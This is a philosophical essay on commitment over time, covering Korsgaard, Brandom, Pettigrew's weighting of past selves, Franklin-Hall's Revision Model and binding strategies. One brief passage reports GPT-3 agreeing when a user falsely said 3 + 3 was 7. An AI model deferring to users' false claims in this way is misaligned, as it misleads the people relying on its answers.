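The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, asks what separates an action from a mere event. In the picture of the mind she attributes to Hume, reason and passion are rival forces, and a person does whatever the winner drives her to do. In the picture she finds in Plato and Kant, they have different jobs, like the parts of a government, where passion makes proposals and reason decides on them. An action then comes from the person as a whole rather than from a force within her.

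To decide on a proposal, a person needs something to decide by. As Garnett explains in a critical notice, Korsgaard thinks that human beings, unlike other animals, can step back from their desires and choose which to act on, and that this requires a principle of choice. Suppose Sartre's gambler decided to stay away from the table tonight, with no regard for what he should do on any similar night. Korsgaard calls this particularistic willing and argues that it is impossible. Her argument, which Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, sets out and criticises, runs roughly as follows:

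1. When you act, you must regard yourself as the cause of what you do, rather than another person or some incentive in you.
2. You must therefore be able to distinguish yourself from the incentive you act on.
3. If you will for this occasion only, you identify completely with that incentive, and the distinction disappears.
4. There is then no agent left to do the willing, only "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses".

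If this is right, anyone who acts is committed beyond the present occasion. But Korsgaard treats the principles an agent acts on as provisional, so an agent who meets an unforeseen exception can amend her principle and still be acting on one.

Korsgaard also replies directly to the view that an agent is really a series of time-slices. Derek Parfit argued that no deep fact makes you the same person as whoever will occupy your body in the future. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard answers that even if he is right, you have practical reasons to regard yourself as the same agent. She argues that you think of yourself as one person now because you have conflicting desires but only one body to act with, so you have to settle on something. Most of what people do also takes time, and you could not do it if you identified only with the present moment. Hedden could accept all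 this and say that each time-slice should consider what later ones are likely to do. He would still deny that the later ones must do what it decided.

Hinchman attacks the third step of Korsgaard's argument about particularistic willing. She assumes that if you identify completely with an incentive, you disappear and only the incentive is left, but she doesn't explain why the incentive can't be you. Pendlebury (2025) reports a related complaint that her image of stepping back makes a person's own desires look like alien impulses, although many of the critics who make it doubt that she means this. She may instead mean that someone who wills for one occasion at a time has no unity over time, but then she assumes that only a shared principle could supply that unity. Bratman asks why he couldn't decide about the future and trust himself to judge well whether to reconsider, without any general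 principle about when to do so.

Hinchman thinks trust of this kind can hold an agent together over time, provided the agent expects not to regret the trust itself. He supports this with a new version of the toxin puzzle. Suppose you have an important lecture to give on the day you are due to drink the toxin, and reconsidering whether to drink would disrupt your preparation so badly that you would be worse off than if you became ill. You would not regret drinking, and you would regret any reconsideration that led you not to drink. This satisfies Bratman's no-regret condition, but Hinchman thinks you still could not intend to drink. You would be glad to have kept your mind on the lecture, but you would see no sense in having trusted an intention to make yourself ill. If he is right, an agent needs a later standpoint from which trusting the particular intention makes sense, and an unprincipled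 agent can have one. He agrees with Korsgaard that agents have to hold themselves together over time and disagrees only about how they do it.

### Making sense to oneself

David Velleman thinks agents act so as to be intelligible to themselves. As Hinchman describes his view, an intention is an expectation about what you will do, and your desire to make sense of your own behaviour leads you to fulfil it. Someone who expects to spend the evening at home and finds herself at a casino is puzzled by her own behaviour.

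This gives people a motive to follow through, but not obviously a motive to keep good resolutions. Sartre's gambler can make sense of himself by staying away from the table, but if he has already broken a dozen resolutions, he may make better sense of himself as a man who always goes back.

Velleman also has an argument about commitments to other people. Suppose you and another player can talk before playing a prisoner's dilemma, and you promise to cooperate while intending to betray him. Velleman asks how this strategy looks from the other player's point of view. If he sees your strategy, he knows the promise is false, so the strategy is pointless and you should drop it. But if he sees that you have dropped it, he will trust you again, and the strategy would work. You therefore never reach a stable understanding of what you are doing. Velleman concludes that you have a reason to adopt a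 general policy of representing your plans honestly. He allows that a large enough gain or loss can still make deception worth trying.

Hinchman replies that your strategy has to make sense to somebody, but that this doesn't have to be the person you are deceiving. An accomplice, even an imaginary one, could understand it without giving you any reason to abandon it. This seems right about the researcher who quietly switches from standard A to standard B. A co-author who knew about the switch could understand what she was doing without spoiling it, though her readers could not. Velleman's argument therefore doesn't show that concealment would make her unintelligible to herself.

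An agent can't use her own later self as an accomplice in the same way. In the new toxin case, Hinchman imagines you telling the self who will look back that it shouldn't mind your manipulating the self who drinks, because it will benefit. He finds this absurd because all three selves are you. An agent can conspire against someone else and still be a single agent, but she can't form a commitment by conspiring against herself.

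### Staying on course

Nietzsche demands more of an agent. In *On the Genealogy of Morals* he describes a "sovereign individual" who has earned the right to make promises because he knows he is strong enough to keep his word despite accidents or fate. Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, considers this the most memorable picture of agency as follow-through, which Millgram calls determination. For example, wind or children may stop a ball you kick across a car park towards your car, but if you walk there yourself, you lean into the wind, go round the children and still reach the car.

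An agent must be able to resist even good reasons. Millgram describes a friend who has decided to keep one day a week free for the sake of her sanity. There is a convincing reason to do each task on her list that day, and then a colleague is injured and needs someone to cover a class. Any of these reasons could properly override her decision if she didn't handle it well. If she gave way to them all, she would never have a free day, even though she might have been right to give way each time. Paula fails in the same way when she switches between the resistance and her mother.

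Millgram denies that there is an ideal agent, so he does not conclude that everyone should be as much like the sovereign individual as possible. He argues that the traits that keep an agent on course in one setting will throw it off in another. Bratman's planners do well when they have some money in reserve and other people's plans are predictable, but badly in a failed state or when they are so poor that every unexpected bill upsets their plans. An incorruptible official can get things done in a transparent institution but not in one that runs on favours.

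Staying on course can even require an agent to give up its goals. In Millgram's example, a politician who wants to keep serving his constituents and his party has to change his goals regularly, and sometimes his principles. Millgram calls this service a mission. It is never complete, and the politician keeps revising his idea of what it involves. The researcher could say that her mission was to find out whether the treatment works and that A was only a means. But the more freely an agent may reinterpret her mission, the harder it is to say when she has abandoned it, and Millgram gives no rule for telling reinterpretation from abandonment.

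### Judges and precedents

Robert Brandom thinks that to judge or intend something is to undertake a commitment that others may hold you to. A parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things has not claimed anything. Someone who says that a ball is red is also committed to its being coloured, may have to give her reasons, and can't call it green all over without taking back her first claim. Speakers keep track of what each of them is committed to and entitled to say, which Brandom calls deontic scorekeeping.

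In *Deontic Scorekeeping, Commitment Laundering, and the Ring of Gyges*, an essay he describes as impressionistic, Milco imagines people who can't take part. One refuses to accept that what she says commits her to anything later. Another keeps forgetting what she has said. A third talks as though she were making commitments, but her identity isn't stable enough for her to make them. She is the most confusing to deal with because she always seems to be playing. Milco thinks large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, are like this third person.

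Scorekeeping explains why a commitment lasts until the agent withdraws it, but not how she can change the standard she is committed to without just making it up. In his work on Hegel, Brandom models this on a common-law judge who has no statute to apply, only the decisions of earlier judges. She must choose which to treat as precedents and work out the principle behind them, and she may reject some decisions as mistaken. But she must justify her ruling by showing how it brings out something already implicit in the tradition, and later judges will decide whether she has done so. She has authority over what the earlier decisions meant, but she also answers to them, because her ruling will count for nothing if later judges find it unfaithful.

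Suppose the researcher has to defend her move from A to B as such a judge would. If she has learned that A rests on a false assumption, she can say that she chose A to avoid announcing an effect that isn't there, and that she can't rely on it to do that. This justifies dropping A, but not necessarily adopting B, which has a looser cut-off. A test with sound assumptions and a cut-off as strict as A's might be truer to her original decision. To justify B, she would have to show that it guards better against false alarms despite its cut-off.

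If she prefers B because it gives a publishable result, she may be able to say just as fluently that she only ever wanted the truth about the treatment. Clever judges can make most rulings look faithful to precedent, which is a serious weakness in the model if the judge's own story is the only test. Brandom's safeguard is that successors also judge the story. Reviewers can ask whether she would have found the same meaning in her plan if A had produced the effect, and whether she kept to a strict cut-off in earlier studies when it suited her.

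When her values have changed, she needs an aim that connects the old standard to the new one. She might say that she was always trying to protect patients, first from useless treatments and now from the loss of useful ones. If that is true, B may develop her earlier commitment. If she used to care about avoiding false alarms for its own sake, that explanation is false, and she should admit that she is overruling her earlier decision rather than interpreting it. On Brandom's model, she can't ignore that decision even though she no longer agrees with it.

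### A test for commitment

These ideas are hard to apply to an animal or a machine, whose beliefs and reasons are difficult to establish. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes a behavioural test in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*. He starts from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's point that being committed to a norm is more than tending to follow it. A committed agent must be ready to accept criticism when she falls short and to try to do better.

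Fleig-Goldstein argues that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has a capacity he calls meta-reflection. This is the capacity to keep pursuing the goal as well as its constraints allow, changing strategy when those constraints change. An experimenter can test for it by choosing a goal, altering a constraint such as the system's memory, energy or information, and checking whether the system does the best it could under the new constraint. A system that passed every such test would have an absolute commitment. Most systems have bounded commitments, which fail under some constraints. One commitment is stronger than another if it fails under only some of the constraints under which the other fails.

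Fleig-Goldstein's human examples are vegans whose commitments differ in strength. One eats meat when she is very hungry and nothing else is available, another gives in only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. But someone who eats meat on the island may instead believe that veganism has an exception for survival, in which case she breaks no norm of her own. Fleig-Goldstein would distinguish her from the woman who gives in by making it easier to resist meat, for example with a drug that increased grit. The woman who thought she was doing wrong might then stop, while the one who believed in the exception would keep eating.

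A dog that has learned not to take food from the table usually gives in if the temptation grows or nobody will punish it. Some dogs hold out longer, and Fleig-Goldstein counts this as a real but weak commitment. He doesn't count a dog's guilty look, because studies have found that dogs show it when they expect a scolding, even if they have done nothing wrong.

Fleig-Goldstein's AI examples are language and image models, some of them now old. When a user told GPT-3 that 3 + 3 was 7, it would often agree, whereas GPT-4 stuck to 6. He takes this as evidence that GPT-4 had a bounded commitment to norms of rationality. When asked for a room with no elephant, many image models drew a room with an elephant, apologised when corrected and drew another elephant. He says newer models handle this request better but make similar mistakes elsewhere.

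The arithmetic example is weak evidence by his own standard. GPT-4 may just have had a firmer habit of giving the right answer, and one exchange can't show that it changed its strategy to cope with the misleading correction. The example also does little to answer Milco, who thinks a language model's commitments can't be relied on to last through a single session, or even a single document. A model could stand firm in one exchange and still be unreliable in that way.

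Fleig-Goldstein also accepts that a toaster that ordered more bread when it ran out would be committed to making toast. He can even allow that a stream finding its way downhill round obstacles has a very weak commitment. He says these commitments would differ from human ones in degree and would not make toasters or streams responsible for anything. But he began by treating the ability to accept criticism as a feature of commitment, and a stream lacks that ability. The experimenter also chooses the goal, so a system can pass the test without ever having adopted that goal. The test measures how firmly a system holds to a goal, but it doesn't show whether the goal has any claim on an agent now because the agent adopted it earlier.

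It could still help with the researcher, whose motives may be hard even for her to judge. Some journals agree to publish a study before anyone knows the result. If her journal did this and she went back to A, she had probably preferred B to get published. If she still wanted B, a change in her values would better explain her preference.

### Declining to be an agent

The best-known objection to constitutivism is in Enoch's *Agency, shmagency* (2006). He imagines a "shmagent", who is as much like an agent as possible but lacks whatever feature the theory says agents must have. If Korsgaard tells her that she can't act without making herself into a unified self, she can answer that she is happy to do something similar that doesn't count as acting. Someone who moves her bishops like rooks isn't playing chess, but she needs a reason to care about that. Enoch argues that standards built into agency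 likewise have authority only over someone who has a reason to be an agent, and that the nature of agency can't supply that reason.

Some constitutivists, including Ferrero and Velleman, reply that agency is not a game one can decline to play. Anyone who asks whether she has a reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which is something agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't give you a reason to play it well. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, thinks both sides are wrong about where agency's standard gets its authority. In his view, that authority doesn't depend on agency being able to justify itself, so it doesn't matter whether such a justification would be circular.

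Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Parenthood is a rough parallel, since a father has reasons to look after his child even if he had no good reason to become a father. The argument is a good answer to the demand for a reason to be an agent, but constitutivists still have to show that agency gives people reasons to keep their commitments.

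How much a shmagent would lose depends on which kind of agency she declines. A person who never became Nietzsche's sovereign individual could still have friends, a job and a happy life, even if she gave up easily on difficult plans. As Bagnoli reads him, the philosopher Bernard Williams thought that unity over time was neither feasible nor desirable, and that people judge what matters from where they stand now. But someone who stopped doing anything that takes longer than a moment would give up almost everything. Agency of that minimal kind requires so little that even Sartre's gambler has it, since he walks to the casino and places his bets.

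Someone who declined to take part in Brandom's scorekeeping would lose a good deal, since nobody could take her word for anything. That gives her a strong reason to take part, but an ordinary one, of the kind a defender of the time-slice view already accepts.

### Why this commitment?

Even if an agent must have some commitments, it doesn't follow that she must keep any particular one. A researcher who abandons A but goes on paying her rent, teaching her classes and keeping her promises to her children is plainly still an agent.

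Korsgaard can reply that unity comes in degrees, and that people become a little more like a heap of impulses each time they act on no principle. This applies to a person who switches on a whim. It applies less clearly to the researcher, who might be dishonest but consistently follow the principle of using whichever test will get her published. To answer this case, Korsgaard needs her further claim that Kant's moral law is a standard internal to action, so that a bad principle unifies an agent less well than a good one. The objection then becomes a dispute about whether morality follows from agency.

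Fleig-Goldstein thinks there is no exact number of speeding tickets after which a driver should lose her licence, or of broken promises after which someone should lose the trust of others. The judgement depends on why the person failed. If you had agreed to write a paper with a colleague, losing your spouse might excuse you from finishing it, but a new passion for Lego would not. A single lapse can deserve blame without showing that the person is incapable of commitment, but someone who never improves after repeated correction may be. On this view, a particular commitment matters as part of a pattern, but that doesn't explain why someone should keep it when breaking it would leave the pattern much the same.

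Brandom's answer is the most direct because he doesn't have to derive a commitment to standard A from the nature of agency in general. The researcher undertook to use A, and her readers are entitled to hold her to it until she takes it back. She can do this by telling them that she no longer stands by A and reporting what both tests show. If she changes her mind and tells nobody, then on Brandom's account she is still committed to A, as her readers will assume.

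## Do abandoned values and standards still count?

If the researcher tells her readers that she no longer stands by standard A, and reports what both tests show, she has done what she owed them. But for years she cared above all about never announcing an effect that isn't there, and she designed her study around that concern. The concern might still have some claim on her, and whether it does could depend on how she came to give it up. She may have found her old standard mistaken, for example by learning that A rests on a false assumption. She may have outgrown it, so that she still understands the case for strictness but now cares more about not missing a useful treatment. Or she may have lost it without reflection, because it faded while she was busy with other things or an illness destroyed her grasp of it.

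### Past desires

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) quotes two philosophers on ambitions they no longer had. When he was young, Derek Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later lost the desire. He asks whether that gives him any reason to write poems now. As a boy, Richard Hare wanted to drive trains. He asks whether that should count if someone offers him the job just as he is about to start a doctorate in Greek literature. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago.

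Counting past desires would have odd results. In Brandt's example, a six-year-old wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday, but at fifty he no longer wants to. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, adds that if past desires counted, we would have more reason to satisfy a desire the longer we had held it, so a prudent person would need to keep records. Many old desires lapse because they depended on a condition that no longer holds. The child, for instance, presumably wants the ride because he expects to enjoy it. Parfit's ambition to write poems had no such condition, yet it still seems to give him no reason to write them.

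Abandoned values may differ from abandoned desires. Parfit observed that someone whose fundamental values change must think the new ones better supported, so she will treat the old ones like beliefs she has rejected. That seems right for a value she has found mistaken. It is less clear for one she has outgrown. The researcher, for example, may think that reasonable people could accept either her old or her new balance between false alarms and missed treatments. It is also less clear if she lost the old value without reflection, because then she never judged the new one to be better.

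Parfit's best-known case of lost ideals, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), also involves a promise. A young Russian in the nineteenth century expects to inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and in middle age he does ask. As Pettigrew reports, Parfit held that to release someone from a promise, you must be the person who received it and also have a strong psychological connection to your earlier self, through shared memories, beliefs and so on. So the Russian can't release his wife from her promise if he has changed enough.

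This may explain why she should keep her promise, but it doesn't show that his old ideals have any claim on him. If he had learned that the gift would ruin the peasants, he could explain this to his younger self, who would probably agree to revoke it. If he has merely grown fond of being rich, his younger self would be horrified, since her promise was meant to guard against that change. But without his wife, he would be much like the researcher with her private notebook.

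### Giving past selves a share in the decision

Pettigrew thinks that discarded values can have a claim on the agent even if she has promised nobody anything. He treats a person as a group whose members are her selves at different times. The present self makes the decisions, but she makes them on behalf of the whole group. She should use her own beliefs about what is likely to happen, because they take in everything her earlier selves knew, and a weighted average of what all the selves value. In a slightly simplified notation, the value of an option *a* is

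V(a) = Σ P(s : a) × Σ αᵢ × Uᵢ(s)

The first sum runs over the possible states of the world, and P(s : a) is the present self's confidence in state s, supposing she chooses *a*. The second sum runs over her selves. Uᵢ(s) is how much the self at time i values that state, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1.

Pettigrew's main example is Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician and cared most about the emotional side of life. Then her values suddenly flipped, and she now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, some friends ask her to join their band and a university offers her a place. The numbers below are invented to show how the method works, on the assumption that she knows what each choice would lead to.

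| Option | Past self | Present self | Future self | Total with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.25, 0.45, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: join the band | 10 | 2 | 3 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Y: study physics | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.75 |

With the first set of weights, the band scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.9, and physics wins narrowly. Moving 0.05 from the present self to the past self reverses the result. If the future self's weight stays at 0.3, the two options tie when the past self's weight is about 0.21. The present and future selves both prefer physics, but the past self can outweigh them with so small a weight because she cares much more about the choice. That comparison makes sense only if all three selves measure value on the same scale.

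### What could fix the weights

Brandt's position implies that every past self should always have a weight of zero, so Pettigrew needs only one good counterexample to refute it. One that Brandt attributes to Parfit and James Griffin concerns a lifelong atheist, whom Pettigrew calls Bill. Bill has always valued facing death without the comfort of religion, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If his past values count for nothing, it seems that he should send for one, which many people find hard to accept. Brandt replied that we can ignore Bill's new desire because it is not "ideal". But Pettigrew points out that if we ignore both the new desire and the old values, Bill has nothing left to decide by.

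Pettigrew's own explanation is that Bill hasn't changed his values. He is still an atheist at heart, and fear is tempting him to act against what he cares about. Pettigrew compares him with Brenda, an atheist who is so moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to the Vatican that she converts. She is fatally injured in a car accident on her way home, and few people would object if she asked for a priest. The comparison suggests that we hesitate over Bill because we doubt that his change of heart is real. That explanation gives his past values no independent weight.

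Pettigrew finds a better counterexample in what we owe people who have made sacrifices for us. Roshni's grandmother gave up much of her painting and walking to teach her poetry, music and mathematics. Roshni knows that her grandmother, who has since died, wanted her to go to university. Roshni leans slightly against going, but she could reasonably let her grandmother's wish tip the balance. Blandine's younger selves also gave up things like evenings with friends to practise and study, and without that work she would not have her university offer. Pettigrew concludes that she may give their values some weight, then argues that she must. His Beneficiary Principle holds that a self who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by her past selves is obliged to give their preferences some weight. A larger sacrifice makes the obligation stronger and raises the minimum weight.

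The obvious difference between the cases is that Roshni's grandmother died still valuing education, whereas Blandine abandoned music. Pettigrew answers that if Blandine is a group of selves, the past selves who valued music never abandoned it either, because they stopped existing while they still valued it. This answer will persuade only people who take the idea of a group of selves fairly literally.

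Pettigrew also considers, but rejects, the view that values are beliefs about what is really worthwhile. On that view, Blandine would have taken account of her past self's wisdom in forming her present values, but Roshni might not have taken account of her grandmother's. The view still suggests a useful distinction. Blandine has already considered the case for music if she thought hard about it before giving it up, but she may never have done so if her love of it simply vanished.

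Pettigrew's definition of a sacrifice raises a more serious difficulty. He doesn't want people to be able to create obligations by doing favours for the sake of a return, so he counts those favours as investments. By this definition, Roshni's grandmother made no sacrifice if she taught her so that she would go to university. Similarly, if Blandine practised for years in order to become a musician, she was investing in her own future, and she owes her past selves nothing under the principle. To get his result, Pettigrew has to suppose that her past selves worked to put her in a good position to choose. But selves who wanted her to have a choice have less to complain about when she chooses physics. The principle therefore gives the least protection to someone who pursued her old aim most single-mindedly, which seems the wrong way round.

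Pettigrew's other suggestions don't settle the weights either. He thinks we should give more weight to selves we are more closely connected to, and he counts both shared values and sacrifice as connections. These conflict when someone's values have changed. Blandine shares few values with the musician she used to be, but owes her a good deal for her sacrifices. He denies that rationality requires equal weights, because they could alienate people from their own decisions. In a 2021 post on the Open for Debate blog, *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he accepts that his constraints leave "a lot of wiggle room". Blandine can use the method to see what her decision depends on, but it can't settle the decision when a shift of 0.05 reverses the answer.

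### Debts to a younger self

Austin Chen, who still goes to mass partly for the sake of his 17-year-old self, defends a similar idea in *What We Owe the Past*. He imagines a conservationist who leaves a fund to protect rainforests. Her grandchildren laugh at her will and spend the money on exterminating nearly every species, sparing six very cute ones. If this seems wrong, he argues, we owe something to people in the past, including our own younger selves. He says that ignoring everything his younger self valued would be "a kind of murder", but he thinks the obligation is limited and looks for easy ways to meet it.

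One reader replied that the conservationist is on the side most of us favour. If she had wanted the six cute species and her grandchildren had saved the rainforest, few people would think they had wronged her. Another reader offered a dilemma. If the younger and older Austin are two people, the older one has no more reason to go to mass than if a friend from ten years ago, now dead, had wanted him to. If they are one person, he may change his mind, as anyone may. Someone replied to the first half of the dilemma that other people's wishes can affect us, and we can want to compromise with them, without feeling obliged to comply fully. That is fair, but it reduces the debt to a reason to be considerate.

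A further objection is that you don't need to consult your earlier self before breaking a promise to yourself. If you now think breaking it is a good idea, your earlier self would have come to agree, because you are that person and you did. Austin replied with the example of promising himself he would go to the gym and then waking up feeling lazy. His laziness would not have convinced him last week that he should skip it. The objection works when he has learned something that shows the promise was a mistake, but not when his resolve has merely worn off.

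Austin also hopes that his 37-year-old self will honour what he values now, and he thinks it would be inconsistent to expect this while ignoring his 17-year-old self. The philosopher Dale Dorsey gives a more careful version of this argument. Someone who starts knitting a sweater relies on her future self to finish it, so Dorsey thinks it is unfair of her to disregard the projects of her past selves.

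### What later choices do to earlier effort

Antti Kauppinen's *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* raises much the same dilemma for Dorsey that Austin's reader raised for Austin. If the knitter's past, present and future selves are distinct, she may be treating her past self badly, but she isn't failing in anything she owes to herself. If they are a single agent, the puzzle disappears, because her past efforts are her own and she has the same reason to care whether they succeed as she does with her present ones.

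On the usual view of sunk costs, this concern is a mistake because nothing she does now can change the past. Kauppinen accepts that it is irrational to honour sunk costs, but he defines them more narrowly, as past investments whose value for you no later action can noticeably change. If you buy a concert ticket and someone then gives you one for a band you prefer, the price of the first ticket is sunk, because using that ticket won't make buying it a noticeably better investment. Other investments aren't sunk, because later events can change what earlier ones amounted to. The philosopher Arthur Danto observed that even a perfect chronicler in 1618 could not have known that the Thirty Years War had begun.

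Kauppinen applies this to a lawyer, Jerry, who nearly destroyed himself through drink and drugs in his twenties. Jerry can work for a charity that helps immigrants or for one that helps young people, many of them with addictions. He would be equally happy and do equal good in either job. But if he works with the young people, he can use what he learned from his worst years, and those years will have contributed to something worthwhile. Kauppinen thinks this makes Jerry's past better for him, and that he has a self-interested reason to choose that job. By the same reasoning, a biologist who has spent nine years campaigning successfully against a harmful cattle feed has a self-interested reason not to join the company that sells it, if her move would lead to the campaign's defeat.

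Jerry's case shows that the benefit doesn't depend on honouring an old aim, since his aim in those years was to get drunk. An old desire also counts for nothing by itself. Kauppinen agrees that wanting a roller-coaster ride at 11 is no reason to take one at 50. But if someone has worked on a collection of poems and given up trying to publish it, it would be good for him if a friend found a publisher. Kauppinen's explanation is that the poet pursued a worthwhile aim and didn't just wish for something. So Parfit's old ambition to be a poet would matter more if he had written many poems.

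For Kauppinen, how an agent lost her aim matters only indirectly. He imagines an engineer who is close to a breakthrough in solar cells when a cult converts him to the aim of filling a lake with rubbish. Kauppinen thinks it would be better for the engineer to finish the solar cells, provided that this had no major drawbacks of other kinds. If the engineer had instead left the cult for engineering, he should stick to engineering, because in both cases Kauppinen goes by which aim is worth more. When two aims are equally worthwhile, he gives priority to the present one, because plans could not serve their purpose if an agent treated her actual aims like any other possible aims.

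On this account, the researcher who has outgrown A has no reason to go back to it. She does have a reason not to let her year of careful measurement go to waste, but she can avoid that by using the data to answer the question she now cares about.

### Revising a value and losing one

Franklin-Hall argues that whether a person's abandoned value still counts can depend on how she lost it. He asks what carers should count as being in the interests of someone who no longer values what she used to. Under his Revision Model, her former value no longer counts if she is answerable for the change, meaning that it makes sense to ask her why she changed her mind and to judge whether she did so well or badly. Otherwise, it still does.

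The argument starts from the idea that to value something is to judge, subject to revision, that it is worthwhile in one's own life. Anyone who takes a person's judgements seriously has to let later ones replace earlier ones. Weighing both would ignore that she has made up her mind. But a new outlook counts as a revision only if she can still understand and appreciate what she saw in the old one. If she has lost that ability, her old value remains her last real judgement on the matter.

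Franklin-Hall uses several cases to show where the line falls:

- Don meant to stay a bachelor all his life. He now has a wife and child, is very happy, and finds his old outlook alien. He can still see what appealed to him about having no family responsibilities, so he is answerable, and his former wish doesn't count.
- Someone with the kind of amnesia found in films forgets her whole life before an accident but can think as well as ever. Other people can tell her what she used to value and why, and she can consider those reasons afresh. Her old values don't count either.
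- Mr. Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease, walks around his care home half dressed. He used to think privacy essential to dignity, and now he can't feel any of that concern. He isn't answerable for the change, so privacy may still be in his interests.

A person who lets an ideal fade because she is too busy to think about it is also answerable for losing it, since she could have thought about it. A lost value therefore keeps its claim on her only if she lost the capacity to reflect on it, not if she merely failed to reflect.

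This makes the account less useful to someone wondering what to do about her own past values. If she understands an old value well enough to ask whether it should still guide her, she is answerable for having dropped it, and so on this account it should not. This applies to the researcher whether she found A mistaken, outgrew it or just drifted away from it. She may still ask whether she had good reason to change, as Brandom's judge must when she overrules a precedent, but A has no standing of its own. Only other people, deciding on her behalf, could have reason to honour a standard she had lost in the way the Revision Model requires.

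### Advance directives in dementia

People who expect to lose the capacity to make decisions can write an advance directive, which tells doctors and carers how to treat them when that happens. The hardest cases arise when the patient no longer cares about what she wrote, or seems to want something else. Psychiatric self-binding directives usually cover a crisis from which the patient expects to recover, so she can later say whether she is glad others followed her instructions. Someone with advanced dementia will probably never be able to look back like this, so Bratman's no-regret condition gives little help.

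As Franklin-Hall explains the debate, Ronald Dworkin thought that we have two kinds of interests. Experiential interests concern having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests concern what makes a life good as a whole, such as achievements, relationships and living up to one's ideals, and they depend partly on the person's own convictions. While someone has a view of her life as a whole, that view has authority. When she no longer has such a view, Dworkin would have us go back to the one she used to hold.

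Rebecca Dresser objected that a patient's interests depend on the patient's present capacities. Dignity and privacy may matter greatly to most people, but she called it "nonsense" to claim that they affect the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairments. Dresser also pointed out that people may wrongly predict what living with dementia will be like, which is a reason for caution about directives even if past values count.

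Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between them. She agreed with Dworkin that former values can matter, but only once the patient can no longer value anything, or, in her later work, can no longer care about anything. Franklin-Hall objects with the example of Ms. Bell, who always wanted to keep certain heirlooms in the family and now happily gives them to neighbours. Suppose that at 85 she has forgotten her old wish but still cares about making people happy, and that by 88 she cares about nothing. Jaworska's view implies that keeping the heirlooms does not benefit her at 85 but becomes good for her again at 88. It seems more plausible that her old wish matters throughout her impairment or not at all.

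The Revision Model avoids this by taking values one at a time. Ms. Bell can have an interest in keeping the heirlooms, because she can no longer understand why they mattered, and also an interest in the pleasure she gets from giving. For cases where these interests conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining Ms. Bell as she was just before her illness. The earlier Ms. Bell watches her present self, sympathises with what that self cares about, and knows that she is about to take her place. Carers should ask what the earlier Ms. Bell would want. She might well decide that the heirlooms matter less than she had thought.

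The test arguably favours the healthy self, since her judgement still decides. Franklin-Hall admits this but sees no alternative, because only the healthy self can consider both points of view. Some people with dementia might reject the test altogether. Christine Bryden, who has lived with dementia for many years, writes that "meaning is what I can find in this present moment". Franklin-Hall replies that he gives weight to her present concerns too, and that many people in the early stages would be comforted to know that their families will remember what they cared about. He concedes that he can't refute someone who thinks that respecting a person means attending only to her present outlook.

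He also avoids building his case on decisions about life and death, because they raise further moral questions and can force a choice between the two outlooks. The family of someone who once valued privacy can close her door and still let her enjoy company, but a doctor cannot partly carry out a request for euthanasia. In April 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands ruled that a doctor may act on such a request if the patient wrote it while competent, even if she now has advanced dementia and can no longer express her will. The doctor must still meet the other legal conditions, including that the patient's suffering is unbearable and has no prospect of improvement. Her present state therefore matters as well as her past wishes, and the ruling doesn't settle the case on which Dworkin and Dresser disagree most, that of a patient who once asked to die in these circumstances and now seems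 content.

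## Hard barrier or cost: how strong a binding should be

If a past decision, such as the patient's request in the Dutch ruling, should count for something, we must also say how much. An agent can often choose how strong to make a commitment.

### Forms of binding

A binding can take at least five forms:

- Deleted option: the agent can no longer depart from the commitment. Ulysses at the mast could not have swum to the Sirens.
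- Absolute prohibition: the agent could depart but must not, however much she would gain. A gambler who won't place a bet for any prize has adopted one.
- Exclusionary reason: this is Joseph Raz's term for a reason not to act on certain other reasons. The researcher's registration might exclude her career as a reason for switching tests, while still letting her switch because A rests on a false assumption.
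- Threshold: the agent may depart only if the gain exceeds a certain amount.
- Price: the agent may depart whenever she likes, but she loses something by doing so, such as a deposit.

Deleted options and absolute prohibitions are hard barriers, while thresholds and prices are kinds of friction. An exclusionary reason works like a barrier against some considerations and has no effect on the rest.

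Thresholds and prices can share a formula. Let *g* be how much better departing looks than keeping the commitment, *v* how much better it really is, and *c* the strength of the binding. If keeping the commitment counts as 0, then:

- Threshold: depart only if *g* > *c*, and receive *v*.
- Price: depart only if *g* > *c*, and receive *v* − *c*.

When *c* = 0, there is no binding, and the agent departs whenever departing looks better. When *c* is larger than any gain she will ever see, she never departs, and the binding works like a barrier. A threshold leaves her better off than a penalty of the same strength, because she loses nothing when she is right to depart. But she has to enforce the threshold herself, at the moment when she most wants to ignore it, whereas someone else can collect a penalty.

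### A worked comparison

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novelist has committed herself to writing every evening this month. Tonight, one of three equally likely things will happen. A neighbour may invite her to dinner, which is worth 4 more to her than writing. An old friend may be passing through town, and seeing the friend is worth 12 more than writing. Or her former drinking companions may call. Going out with them looks worth 6 more than writing, but it would ruin the rest of her week and is actually worth 20 less.

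If nothing binds her, she accepts whatever comes, and her expected value is (4 + 12 − 20)/3 = −1.33. A barrier keeps her at her desk, so her expected value is 0. With a threshold of 8, she goes out only for her friend, and her expected value is 12/3 = 4. If the 8 is deducted when she goes out, she makes the same choices, but her expected value falls to (12 − 8)/3 = 1.33.

The table also shows what happens if the drinking is less harmful, or if it looks more attractive.

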